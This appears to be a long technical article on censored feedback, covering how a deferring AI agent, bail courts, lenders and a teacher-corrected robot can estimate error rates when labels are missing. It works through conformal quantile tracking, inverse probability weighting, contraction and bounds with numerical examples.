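# Censored feedback: recalibrating an agent that sees the right answer mainly when it defers

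## What a deferring agent sees and what it never sees

Censored feedback is information that is missing because of the decision itself. A bank that refuses a loan cannot observe whether the applicant would have repaid it. Automated systems have the same problem when they pass their harder cases to someone else and keep the easier ones, because someone checks the cases they pass on but often nobody checks the ones they keep.

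The agent receives a stream of cases, such as customer questions, medical scans or chatbot prompts, and works out an answer to each, along with a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence reaches a set level, called the deferral threshold, the agent acts autonomously on its own answer. Otherwise it defers, and a mentor (a human expert or a stronger model) decides the case. The mentor's answer also serves as the label, which shows whether the agent's answer would have been right. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, call this a natural design for large language models, with the model handling routine queries and human experts taking the uncertain ones. They assume that the experts always answer correctly. Real mentors make mistakes, but the assumption simplifies the arithmetic, and the difficulty exists even when mentors are always right.

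A confidence threshold chosen before launch will not stay right, because the relation between confidence and accuracy changes as users, topics or the model change. Operators therefore want to recalibrate the agent by moving the threshold during use so that the error rate stays near a chosen target, but to do that they need to know the error rate.

### The update when every label arrives

The standard method comes from online conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that attaches a prediction set to each forecast. A prediction set is a set of candidate answers, and its coverage is the share of cases in which it contains the right one. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a one-line rule that corrects the coverage as results come in. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*,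 gave it the form now called quantile tracking:

q_{t+1} = q_t + γ(err_t − α)

Here t is the round number, and each round has one case. Every candidate answer has a score that measures how badly it fits the model's forecast. The set contains all answers that score at or below the cutoff q_t, so a higher cutoff means a larger set. err_t is 1 if the right answer was outside the set (a miss) and 0 if it was inside (a hit). The target α is the share of misses the operator will tolerate, and the step size γ is a small positive number. A miss raises the cutoff by γ(1 − α), and a hit lowers it by γα. When α is 10%, one miss raises the cutoff as much as nine hits lower it.

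Why this works takes three lines. Write the update out for rounds 1 to T and add everything up. All the intermediate cutoffs cancel, which leaves

q_{T+1} − q_1 = γ × (sum of err_t − α over all T rounds).

Dividing both sides by γT gives

(average of err_t) − α = (q_{T+1} − q_1) / (γT).

The gap between the actual error rate and the target equals the cutoff's net change divided by γT, where γ is the step size and T is the number of rounds. The cutoff stays within a fixed range. If it rises above the highest possible score, every answer enters the set, so a miss is impossible and the cutoff moves back down. It moves back up if it falls below the lowest score, because the set is then empty and a miss is certain. The gap therefore shrinks to zero as T grows, with no assumption about where the data come from. For scores between −b and b and a cutoff that starts at zero, Angelopoulos and colleagues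 show that the gap is at most (b + γ)/(γT).

The guarantee applies only to the average, and it tightens slowly. Gibbs and Candès, whose version moves the nominal error level instead of the cutoff, used a step of 0.005 and a starting level of 10%. With those values, their worst-case bound allows the average error rate to miss its target by 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and by just under 0.2 points after 100,000. In practice, their method stayed close to 90% coverage on daily stock volatility, while coverage with a fixed level fell far below that for Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. (They chose the four stocks they display because the fixed level failed on them, but the adaptive version did well on all twelve they examined.) A larger step tightens the bound but makes the cutoff move more. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) point out in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a constant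 step moves the cutoff after every observation, so coverage keeps fluctuating even on stable data.

To apply the rule to deferral, let q_t be the deferral threshold and let err_t equal 1 only if the agent acted in round t and was wrong. The argument still gives an upper bound on the error rate. When the threshold is above 1, the agent sends every case to the mentor and makes no errors of its own, so the threshold comes back down. It can never pass 1 + γ, so the average error rate can exceed α by at most (1 + γ − q_1)/(γT). There is no similar lower bound, since an agent that acts on everything may still be right every time, but an operator wouldn't want one anyway.

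The sum runs over all rounds, so each round has to supply its err_t. In stock forecasting this is easy, because the market publishes tomorrow's price whatever anyone predicted. When a deferring agent defers, err_t is 0 by definition, so it needs no label. When it acts autonomously, err_t depends on a label that it doesn't receive. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, a paper on robots with part-time human teachers, note that err_t has a value at every step even if nobody can observe it. If an agent skips the unobserved rounds, its guarantee covers only the rounds it included.

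### One thousand cases

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 cases with a threshold of 0.80. It defers 200 of them, and the mentor's labels show that its own answer would have been wrong in 60. It acts on the other 800 and is wrong in 40, but nobody reports those errors.

The true error rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%, but the two obvious ways to estimate it from this record both get it wrong. One treats the labeled cases as typical, which gives 60 out of 200, or 30%. This is too high because the agent deferred those cases when it was unsure. The other counts the 800 unlabeled cases as correct, which gives 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. The operator most needs the selective risk, the share of wrong answers among the cases the agent answered itself. The two estimates of that figure are even further apart, at 30% and 0%.

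| | Wrong among the 800 autonomous actions | Wrong among all 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled cases taken as typical | 30% | 30% |
| Silence taken as success | 0% | 6% |
| Truth | 5% | 10% |
| Truth after a shift | 15% | 18% |

The last row describes a change in the incoming cases, perhaps a new product that customers ask about in familiar words. The agent is as confident as before, but its unseen errors rise from 40 to 120, which triples the selective risk. It still defers 200 cases, and the mentor still overrules it in 60. The record is therefore identical to the one before the shift, and no analysis of those 200 labels can reveal the change. Taken alone, the record is compatible with anything from 0 to 800 unseen errors, or an overall error rate of 6% to 86%.

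A real shift will often affect the deferred cases too, which gives the operator a hint, but it would be unwise to count on one. An agent could also extrapolate by plotting its error rate against its confidence below 0.80 and extending the curve upward. This assumes that the curve continues smoothly past the threshold, and confident mistakes like those in the example violate that assumption.

Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, measured how much coverage on recorded outcomes can differ from coverage on all outcomes, including those never observed. They study systems that choose one of several actions in each round, observe only the outcome of the chosen action, and keep a prediction set for every action. The standard update keeps average coverage on target over the recorded outcomes. Yet in one of their examples, where the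 minimum chance of choosing an action was one in a thousand, sets with a nominal coverage of 90% contained only about 42% of the outcomes that the action with the worst coverage would have produced. They also construct a case in which methods that calibrate each action on its own recorded outcomes keep a fixed coverage gap however much data they collect. The bias arises not from rarity alone but because the choice of action depends on the circumstances of the case, as a deferral depends on confidence.

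### Two drifts and a lock-in

What happens when an agent feeds such a record into the update? Set the target α at 4% of all cases, or 40 uncorrected errors per thousand, and the step γ at 0.001. With complete labels the threshold would end the thousand cases where it began: 40 errors push it up by 0.96γ each, 960 other rounds pull it down by 0.04γ each, and the two cancel. After the shift, 120 errors would raise it by 80γ, from 0.80 to 0.88, and the agent would start to defer more. (These sums hold the counts fixed while the threshold moves, which is close enough over one batch.)

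Without labels for the 800 cases it doesn't defer, an agent that updates only on labeled cases and counts each overruled answer as an error sees 60 errors in 200 rounds and raises its threshold by 52γ. It then defers more cases. The added cases are easier, so the error rate among labeled cases falls, but it stays above the 4% target because 10% of the agent's answers are wrong even when it defers everything. The threshold keeps rising until the mentor decides every case. This harms no one except the mentor, whose workload has grown fivefold, but the agent is no longer useful.

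Treating silence as success moves the threshold the other way, and this is the dangerous drift of the two. Each autonomous action counts as correct and each deferral counts as 0, so every round lowers the threshold by 0.04γ. After 20,000 cases it has fallen from 0.80 to zero, and the agent no longer defers. The 60 answers per thousand that the mentor used to overrule now go out uncorrected along with the other 40. The agent receives no more labels, and its record looks perfect because every action counts as correct.

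An agent that keeps a separate estimate for each kind of case has the same problem. If it is wrong 30% of the time on one kind of case, the chance that its first five reviewed answers are all right is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about one in six. An agent that concludes from this run that it is reliable starts to act on such cases without deferring, and then gets no more labels for them. Saketos and colleagues describe this trap, in which an estimate that becomes too optimistic too early cuts off the feedback that would correct it. This lock-in only affects estimates that are too optimistic, because an agent that is too pessimistic about a kind of case keeps deferring it and collects labels that correct the estimate.

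Their remedy is to act on a cautious estimate. The agent starts by assuming zero accuracy at every confidence level, then uses a lower confidence bound, the lowest accuracy still reasonably compatible with the reviews so far. When all n reviews have been correct and the planned run is T cases, their formula reduces to exp(−(ln T + ln ln T)/n). With T at 1,000, five correct answers in a row justify an assumed accuracy of only 17%, and a hundred justify 92%. This handles early luck well but not later change, because their analysis assumes that accuracy at each level is constant. Once the estimate is high enough for the agent to act, the agent stops receiving labels at that level too, and would miss the shift in the example.

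Lock-in also occurs when an agent sees labels only if it acts, rather than if it defers. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) consider a lender who learns about repayment only from the loans it grants. If its first rule wrongly rejects a group of good applicants, the data contain nobody from that group. A new rule that still rejects them fits the data as well as one that accepts them, so retraining may never correct the mistake. Court records on bail have the same gap, which researchers in that field call selective labels. Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that a fixed cutoff is the wrong kind of rule to learn from, and propose rules that decide partly by chance so that every part of the population stays in the data.

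### Deferring at random

Randomness helps because it restores overlap, which a plain threshold removes. A case's observation probability is the probability, given what is known beforehand, that its label will be seen. Overlap, which Qiao and colleagues call positivity, means that this probability is above zero for every kind of case. Under a plain threshold, it is 1 for cases below 0.80 and 0 for cases above, so overlap fails for exactly the cases in question.

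Random deferral fixes this. Suppose the agent also sends the mentor a random 5% of the 800 confident cases, which yields 40 extra labels. The agent should expect 2 errors among them before the shift and 6 after. Each of these labels stands for 20 confident cases, so the agent counts each error 20 times, which gives 40 errors before the shift and 120 after. Adding the 60 known errors from ordinary deferrals, which count once each, gives 100 per thousand cases before the shift and 180 after. Both figures match the true ones, so the agent can now see a difference between the two situations.

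The general technique is inverse probability weighting, which counts a label 1/p times if the case had probability p of being observed. A wrong answer then adds 1/p to the tally with probability p and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average. The weights are reliable only if p is correct and the draw depends on nothing else related to the error. A lottery run by a computer meets these conditions by design, but if a busy reviewer skips the tedious cases among the 40, the factor of 20 is no longer correct for the rest. The probabilities can differ between cases. An agent may check risky topics at 20% and harmless ones at 1%, provided that it records the rate for each case and never sets it to zero.

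Zhao and colleagues put the same weight inside the threshold update:

q_{t+1} = q_t + (γ/p_t)(err_t − α) × obs_t

where p_t is the observation probability in round t and obs_t is 1 if the label arrives and 0 if it does not. For a case deferred by lot, let err_t record whether the agent's action would have been wrong. In the example, the expected movement over the thousand cases is then zero before the shift and +80γ after it, the same as with complete labels. The path is rougher, though. A single error among the 40 now lifts the threshold by 19.2γ, where with complete labels it would lift it by 0.96γ.

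Forty labels give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the true rate is 5%, the standard sampling error is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95/40, or just under 3.5 percentage points. About one batch in eight will contain no errors. After the shift, about one batch in twenty will still contain two errors or fewer, which would look normal. To reduce the sampling error to 1 point, the agent needs 475 random labels. If 5% of autonomous cases are labeled, collecting that many takes 9,500 cases. If the error rate changes halfway through, the estimate will mix the old rate with the new one.

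Raising the lottery rate to 20% collects the 475 labels within 2,375 autonomous cases but doesn't reduce the number required. Qiao and colleagues prove that the coverage error of their weighted update shrinks like 1/√(Tp), where T is the number of rounds and p is the smallest observation probability. They also prove that no method that keeps its prediction sets informative can improve on that order. For the 800 confident cases at a 5% lottery rate, Tp is 40, which is the number of labels.

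The mentor now handles 240 cases per thousand, up from 200. The agent would mostly have got the 40 extra cases right, so a manager looking at the review log may well see them as waste. Still, deferring agents have an advantage over lenders and courts. A lender who explores must lend money to people it expects to default, and a court must release people it would otherwise have held. An agent explores by asking the mentor, which takes effort but makes no individual case worse as long as the mentor is reliable.

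### Who sees which label

Labels also go missing in other patterns, and the pattern determines which of these remedies is available. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), a paper on learning when to consult experts, distinguishes full information, where the learner sees how every available action would have done, from bandit feedback, where it sees only how its chosen action did.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* also notes a mixed case, in which outcomes become public every round and only the experts' answers cost money. Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, work with semi-bandit feedback, in which the learner offers a prediction set and sees the right answer only if the set contains it. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, assume the least feedback. Their learner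 either answers or asks for the label, never both, so its answers are never checked. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) deals with delayed labels, and applies the 1/p weight to labels that are lost when a system can track only a few pending cases.

| When the label arrives | Who is in this position | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|
| In every round | A forecaster of prices that the market publishes anyway | Nothing |
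| Only on deferral | An agent with a mentor | Errors in autonomous actions |
| Only on action | A lender, or a judge who decides on bail | What the people turned down or detained would have done |
| Only as right or wrong for the answer given | A chatbot whose users rate its replies | Whether another answer would have been right |
| Only if the prediction set contains it | A system that offers a shortlist | The right answer, whenever the shortlist misses it |
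| At random, with a known probability | A robot whose teacher steps in now and then; an agent that defers by lot | Most individual errors, though not their average rate |
| Late | An agent whose mentor works through a queue | The most recent errors |
| Never | A system whose answers nobody reviews | Every error, until a complaint or an accident reveals it |

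## Bail decisions: outcomes seen only for people who were released

A judge at a bail hearing decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If the judge releases him, the court later learns whether he came back for his hearing and whether the police arrested him again. If the judge detains him, nobody learns what he would have done if released. Court files therefore contain these outcomes only for people whom judges released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this gap in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

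They wanted to know whether algorithms make better predictions than the people who now make the decisions, and looked at data from health care and insurance as well as criminal justice. Running an algorithm on old cases can't reveal all its mistakes, because there is no outcome to check when it would release someone whom the judge jailed. The missing outcomes also affect training. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on released defendants estimates how likely a person is to fail given that a judge thought him safe to release, rather than how likely defendants in general are to fail.

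### What the judge knew and the file omits

Inverse probability weighting can correct this if the file contains everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. But judges also see things that aren't in the file. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files, but half of them arrive with relatives who promise to get them to court. The judge notices the relatives and releases 90% of that half and 30% of the others.

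| | Defendants | Released | Failures among the released | Failures if the judge had released everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With relatives in court | 500 | 450 | 45 | 50 |
| Without | 500 | 150 | 60 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 105 | 250 |

The true failure rate is 25%, but among released defendants it is 105 out of 600, or 17.5%. Weighting doesn't correct this, because all the files look the same and an analyst can only estimate one release probability, 60%. Counting every released defendant 1/0.6 times turns 105 failures into 175 per thousand, which is 17.5% again. Weighting by the correct probabilities, 90% and 30%, would give 45/0.9 + 60/0.3, or 250 per thousand, but the analyst can't know who had relatives in the room. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but leave it near 17.5%.

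### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues got around this by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, each judge sees the same mix of defendants, including the same mix of unrecorded facts. A lenient judge's files then contain outcomes for many people whom a strict judge would have jailed. Their method, contraction, uses those outcomes to evaluate a stricter rule:

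1. Take the most lenient judge. Say she heard 1,000 cases and released 900 people, of whom 180 failed.
2. Train the algorithm on other cases, then rank her 900 released defendants by predicted risk.
3. Choose a stricter judge for comparison. Say he heard 1,000 cases and released 800 people, of whom 140 failed.
4. Move the riskiest 100 of the lenient judge's 900 into jail on paper, so that 800 remain released, and count the failures among those 800.

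If 70 of the 100 had failed, 110 failures would remain, which is 30 fewer than the strict judge had after releasing the same number of people. All of these outcomes are known, because everyone the algorithm would release was actually released.

The comparison depends on cases being assigned to judges at random. If the lenient judge works the shift that handles petty theft, her defendants are safer than the stricter judge's, and the algorithm will look better than it is. The method also can't evaluate a rule that releases a larger share of defendants than the lenient judge did. If she releases 90%, her files can be used to evaluate a rule that releases 80%, but not one that releases 95%. If her caseload is small, the count in step 4 will be noisy.

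The test also has a subtler limit, because it evaluates a joint rule: the lenient judge jails her 100 and the algorithm picks 100 more. An algorithm on its own would jail the 200 people it considers riskiest, who might include only 70 of her 100. It would then release 30 people whose outcomes nobody knows and jail 130 of those she released. Its total failures would be the known failures among the remaining 770 people she released, plus between 0 and 30 more. This limit matters less the more the algorithm agrees with the lenient judge about whom to jail.

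### New York City

In 2018, the same five researchers, with Kleinberg as first author, published a much larger study of bail, covering 758,027 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Their algorithm used only information available to the judge at the hearing. It was a set of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. To make the assignment of judges close to random, they compared judges who heard cases in the same borough and month and on the same day of the week.

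In their simulations, the algorithm could reduce failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more failures. People usually quote these figures, but they are weaker evidence than the contraction results. The algorithm would release some people whom the judges had jailed, and the simulations fill in their outcomes from released defendants with similar files. Those outcomes can be wrong if the judges relied on facts missing from the files. Contraction, which doesn't fill in any outcomes, also favored the algorithm.

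Another of their findings relies only on observed outcomes. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then failed to appear. If the judges had private information showing that these people were safe to release, fewer of them should have failed to appear. Judges may still have been weighing something other than the risk of a missed court date, such as the effect of jail on a defendant's family or job.

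Rambachan later analyzed 758,027 New York decisions and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. That figure is a share of judges, not of decisions, so it doesn't support the article's inference that algorithms would be 20% more accurate. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) says Ben-Michael and colleagues clarified and improved the earlier heuristics and produced more efficient estimates, which they demonstrated in a criminal justice setting.

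### Bounds, and when they are enough

An analyst can work out a range for the failure rate without assuming anything about hidden facts. In the example with the relatives, the judge jailed 400 of the 1,000 people. If none of those 400 would have failed, the total is 105 failures, and if all of them would have, it is 505. The true rate must therefore lie between 10.5% and 50.5%, whatever the judge knew. The width of the range equals the share of people jailed, which here is 40 percentage points.

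Some questions can be answered even with a range this wide. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether an algorithm already in use could be replaced by one that is both fairer and more accurate. They compare algorithms by their error in each of two groups and by the gap in treatment between the groups. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one. The question matters legally because American employment law can forbid a selection procedure with unequal effects if an equally useful alternative would be less discriminatory.

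Because outcomes are missing for jailed defendants, the errors of both the current algorithm and any alternative are uncertain. But the same assumption about what those defendants would have done must apply to both algorithms, and some algorithms do worse under every possible assumption.

Suppose each group contains 100 people with one kind of file and 100 with another, and judges released 80 of each. Of those released, 4 of the first kind failed and 60 of the second. If everyone had been released, the first kind would have had at most 24 failures (if all 20 jailed people had failed) and the second at least 60 (if none had). An algorithm that jails the first kind and releases the second therefore makes at least 136 errors per group (76 people jailed needlessly and 60 failures), while one that does the opposite makes at most 64. Both release 100 people per group, so the gap in release rates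 between the groups doesn't change.

Liu and colleagues work out the general version, measuring accuracy by classification error and fairness by equal rates of favorable decisions. This fairness measure makes the problem easier because decision rates can be calculated without the missing outcomes. Their method checks whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, it constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They can locate the frontier exactly only if the file contains everything relevant to the selection and every kind of person has some chance of release. Under those assumptions, they return to inverse probability weighting. They are still developing applications to real data, so it isn't clear yet how often the version without these assumptions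 gives a useful answer.

### Judges as a natural experiment

Contraction uses differences between judges to evaluate a stricter rule. These differences can also narrow the range for the whole population. Suppose the court had randomly given another 1,000 defendants from the same pool to a second judge, who releases everyone with relatives in court and 40% of the others. She releases 700 people, of whom 130 fail. Based on her files, the true rate is between 13% and 43%. It must also lie within the first judge's range, but hers is narrower. With many judges, an analyst can take the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit for each kind of file.

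Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assignment of a judge as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the decision but has no connection to the defendant's own risk. They derive the tightest limits that the data allow, then train a classifier to keep its worst-case error within those limits as low as possible. They also ask when the data give an exact rate. For people with the same file, their formula is

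failure rate = Cov(DY, Z) / Cov(D, Z)

where D is 1 for a released defendant, Y is 1 for a failure, Z is the number of the judge, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With two judges this amounts to dividing the extra failures by the extra releases. The second judge released 100 more people than the first and had 25 more failures, which gives 25%, the true rate.

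That worked because she was more lenient by the same 10 percentage points with both kinds of defendant. Suppose instead that she released 90% of those with relatives, as the first judge did, and 50% of those without. She would again release 700 people, but 145 would fail. The formula gives 40 extra failures for 100 extra releases, or 40%, which is the failure rate of defendants without relatives, not of the whole group. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is right exactly when the difference between judges is unrelated to hidden risk. They consider this condition too strong for most purposes, which makes sense because a lenient judge probably differs from a strict one mainly in the doubtful cases.

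The limits still hold despite that failure, but they also depend on random assignment and assume that a released defendant would behave the same way whichever judge released him. A judge who orders weekly check-ins may prevent failures that would have happened under another judge. Comparing the two judges then mixes the effect of release with the effect of supervision.

### When every judge agrees

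Comparing judges cannot help estimate outcomes for people whom every judge jails. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that in New Hampshire, defendants may be ineligible for release after an arrest for murder or for violating a domestic violence protective order. Overlap fails for such people even if the file is complete. Reweighting the data cannot account for them, because nobody like them was released.

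De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest learning from agreement among experts. They first train a model to predict the human decision, which is possible because the data include a decision for everyone. If the predicted chance of a decision that reveals the outcome (release, in the case of bail) is below 5%, they use the experts' judgment as the label. A defendant whom nearly every judge would jail is therefore labeled a failure in the training data. They can apply the usual weights to the remaining cases.

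The researchers tested this on calls to the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The data covered 83,311 referrals concerning 47,305 children from 2010 to 2014, with more than 800 variables per referral. The label was whether the authorities removed the child from home within 730 days, which the researchers knew only for reports that staff investigated. On the real data, the extra labels made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because staff confidently dismissed very few calls. The researchers then altered the data so that staff dismissed many more calls and were always right to do so. A model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, a failure that could not be detected from its score on investigated calls.

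The altered data show that the problem can be serious and hard to notice. They can't show that experts deserve this trust, because the researchers altered the data so that the experts were correct. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, a later paper (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021), says that agreement may come from shared errors or shared bias, and that observed outcomes alone can't rule this out. Its method does guard against a different problem, which is that apparent agreement may be one person's habit. This can happen because each call has only one decision-maker, and night staff may get different calls from day staff. The method estimates how much each worker's past decisions influenced a prediction, and accepts the prediction as a consensus only if it rests on several people's decisions.

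| Method | What it needs | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | The file contains every relevant reason, and every kind of person is sometimes released | Judges who act on unrecorded facts |
| Contraction | Random assignment and a judge more lenient than the rule under test | Judges who see different kinds of defendant |
| Bounds from one judge | Nothing about the judge's reasons | Nothing, but they may be too wide to use |
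| The exact formula from several judges | Random assignment, and differences in leniency unrelated to hidden risk | Extra leniency that goes mainly to riskier or safer people |
| Expert consistency | Experts who are right when they agree | Shared mistakes or prejudice |

### A lender that retrains on its own loans

The bail studies use a fixed set of past decisions, but a lender keeps making new ones. Each version of the lender's rule determines the data for the next. Kilbertus and colleagues showed in their work on lending that this can make a wrong rejection permanent. It also distorts the lender's view of applicants in a way that can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

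Suppose applicants who would repay have credit scores averaging 60, and those who would default have scores averaging 40. The groups are the same size, and scores in each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The lender approves anyone above 50, halfway between the averages, so it approves 84% of those who would repay and 16% of those who would default. Among approved applicants, those who repay average about 63. Those who default average about 55, because the many would-be defaulters with low scores are rejected and the lender never sees them default.

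If the lender now sets its cutoff halfway between the averages it observed, the cutoff rises to 59. When it repeats this with the next batch of loans, the cutoff rises to 65, and the lender approves only about 30% of the people who would repay. The cutoff rises even though the applicants haven't changed, because each cutoff removes the low scores from both groups and the lender treats the averages of the remaining scores as the averages of the full groups. A lender that knows both groups follow bell curves can fit the curves to the scores it sees and reconstruct the rest, but it can't use the loans it grants to check whether the curves keep their shape below the cutoff.

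This gets harder if the lender wants its predictions to be right for particular groups as well as on average. One such standard, multicalibration, requires that about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of repaying do repay, and likewise for other predicted chances, both overall and within each group on a chosen list, such as renters, young applicants or the self-employed. The groups may overlap. The usual method compares the average outcome with the prediction for every combination of group and predicted chance, and shifts the prediction wherever the gap is too large.

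Under a cutoff, the lender can make this comparison only for people it approves. If it lends only to applicants with at least a 70% predicted chance of repaying, it may predict 50% for the self-employed when 80% of them would repay, and never see the repayments that would reveal the mistake. To make the comparison below the cutoff, it could grant some loans there by lottery and weight their outcomes. But a small group may receive few of these loans. If 10,000 applicants fall below the cutoff and 2% of them belong to a certain group, a 5% lottery produces about 10 loans to that group. If about half of its members repay, the standard error of the estimated repayment rate is about 16 percentage points. Splitting the group by predicted chance would leave even fewer loans for each estimate.

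### The same gap, seen from a deferring agent

Judges and lenders learn from the cases in which they took the risk, whereas an agent with a mentor sees the right answer mainly when it avoids the risk by deferring.

Unrecorded reasons for a decision cause most of the difficulty in bail, but they matter much less for an agent that defers to a mentor. The software can log the agent's confidence and the threshold for every case, so nobody has to reconstruct why a case went to the mentor. That advantage disappears if people can also send cases for review because something looks odd to them and don't record why.

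The agent, however, has less overlap than the courts do. A defendant whom one judge jails might have been released by another, so even a strict court usually has some outcomes for doubtful cases, but an agent with a fixed threshold has none for the cases above it. Relying on expert consistency doesn't solve this either. Applied to the agent, it would mean treating confident answers as correct because the agent gives them consistently, when the operator is trying to find out whether they are correct.

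Contraction also works for the agent, but only for estimating the effect of deferring less. Suppose that 80 of the 200 deferrals in the earlier thousand cases had a confidence between 0.70 and 0.80, and that the mentor overruled the agent's answer in 15 of those 80. The operator then knows that lowering the threshold to 0.70 would have saved 80 reviews and let through 15 more errors. The operator can't work out how many errors a threshold of 0.90 would have caught, because the log contains no labels for cases with a confidence between 0.80 and 0.90. That is the estimate an operator needs when unseen errors rise.

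Several thresholds could serve the same purpose as several judges. If the software randomly assigned a threshold of 0.95 to a tenth of all cases, those cases would supply labels up to 0.95, much as a lenient judge's cases do. There would still be no labels above 0.95. An agent that has recalibrated many times also has a history of different thresholds, but that history is a poor substitute for random assignment. The agent used each threshold in a different month, on different cases, so comparing them has the same flaw as comparing a night-shift judge with a day-shift judge.

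## A robot that learns from a teacher's occasional corrections

A robot working beside a person can get labels by stopping to ask what to do, or when the person takes the controls unasked. Zhao and colleagues designed ConformalDAgger for both kinds of feedback. Like the deferring agent, the robot sees the right answer only when it gives up control, but the unrequested corrections also give it a few labels for actions it was about to take by itself.

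The method builds on imitation learning, in which a robot learns a policy, a rule that turns camera images or positions into movements, by copying a person's demonstrations. A copied policy often fails in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. An older method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), therefore runs the robot, records what the person would have done in the situations it reaches, and retrains the policy on the enlarged dataset.

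In later versions, the robot chooses when to ask the teacher. In SafeDAgger, it asks when a classifier predicts that its action would differ from the teacher's. In LazyDAgger, it starts asking in the same way, but takes back control only when its predictions come close to the teacher's actions. EnsembleDAgger trains several policies, and the robot asks when they disagree and a classifier also predicts that its action would differ from the teacher's. In all three, the robot judges its uncertainty by what it learned in training, and the teacher's answers during a run don't change that judgment until the next retraining.

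### How the robot decides to ask

At each step, the policy predicts an action, such as the next position of the gripper. ConformalDAgger places an interval around the prediction, and cutoffs set how far the interval extends on each side. When the teacher supplies an action, the software checks whether that action falls inside the interval and adjusts the cutoffs. The robot asks for help when the interval is wider than a fixed limit. After each episode, the software retrains the policy on the teacher's actions and resets the cutoffs.

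The width depends only on the cutoffs, which depend only on earlier labels. The robot therefore asks for help when its recent labeled actions were far from the teacher's, even if the current step is easy. It defers for stretches of time instead of picking out hard steps.

The observation probability p_t combines both sources of labels. If the teacher steps in with probability c and the robot independently asks with probability r, then p_t = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − r). In the simulations, c is 20% and r rises smoothly with the width. With the limit at 0.06, a width of 0.03 gives a p_t of about 24%, a width of 0.06 gives 60%, and a width of 0.09 gives 96%. On the real arm, the robot asks exactly when the width is above the limit, so p_t jumps from 20% to 100% there.

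### What a rare label does to the cutoff

The cutoffs follow the 1/p-weighted update from the first section, which Zhao and colleagues call intermittent quantile tracking:

q_{t+1} = q_t + (γ_t/p_t)(err_t − α)obs_t

A miss now means that the teacher's action lies outside the interval. When no label arrives, the cutoff stays where it is.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the teacher labels 5% of steps. A labeled miss then raises the cutoff by 0.9γ/0.05, or 18γ, and a labeled hit lowers it by 2γ. Both changes are 20 times as large as with full labels. Nine labeled hits still undo one labeled miss, but they now take about 180 steps to arrive.

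This makes the cutoff less stable. If the miss rate stayed at 10% for 1,000 steps, chance alone would typically move the cutoff by about 42γ, compared with 9.5γ under full labels. The operator can reduce this movement by choosing a smaller γ, but the cutoff then responds more slowly when the teacher changes.

The swings also take up the teacher's time. Suppose the interval is just below the limit on the real arm, where the teacher labels 20% of steps. One labeled miss raises the cutoff by 4.5γ, and the robot starts to ask at every step. Each label now has a weight of 1, so a hit lowers the cutoff by only 0.1γ. With a constant γ, the robot needs 45 hits in a row to bring the cutoff back to where it was, and it asks the teacher at every one of those steps.

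### What the guarantee promises

The weights restore the target error rate on average. To see why, keep γ constant and add up the updates:

q_{T+1} − q_1 = γ × (sum of (obs_t/p_t)(err_t − α) over all T rounds)

Most terms are zero because no label arrived. But if a lottery decides which labels arrive, the factor obs_t/p_t still averages 1, whether the round is a hit or a miss. Taking expectations removes the factor, and dividing by γT gives

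(expected average of err_t) − α = (expected value of q_{T+1} − q_1)/(γT).

If the scores lie between 0 and B and the label probability never falls below p, the cutoff can't move further than B + γ/p from its start. The gap is therefore at most B/(γT) + 1/(pT). With B = 1, γ = 0.05, p = 0.05 and 1,000 rounds, the gap is at most 4 percentage points, and half of that is due to the missing labels.

Zhao and colleagues' Proposition 1 is stronger than this because it applies the bound to the actual error rate after any number of rounds, not the expected rate. That bound can't hold for every run. At a label rate of 5%, about 36% of 20-step runs and 0.6% of 100-step runs contain no labels, so the cutoff never moves. If the teacher's actions always fall outside the interval in such a run, the error rate is 100%, which is 90 points above the target. With the values above, the bound for 100 rounds allows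 only 40 points above the target.

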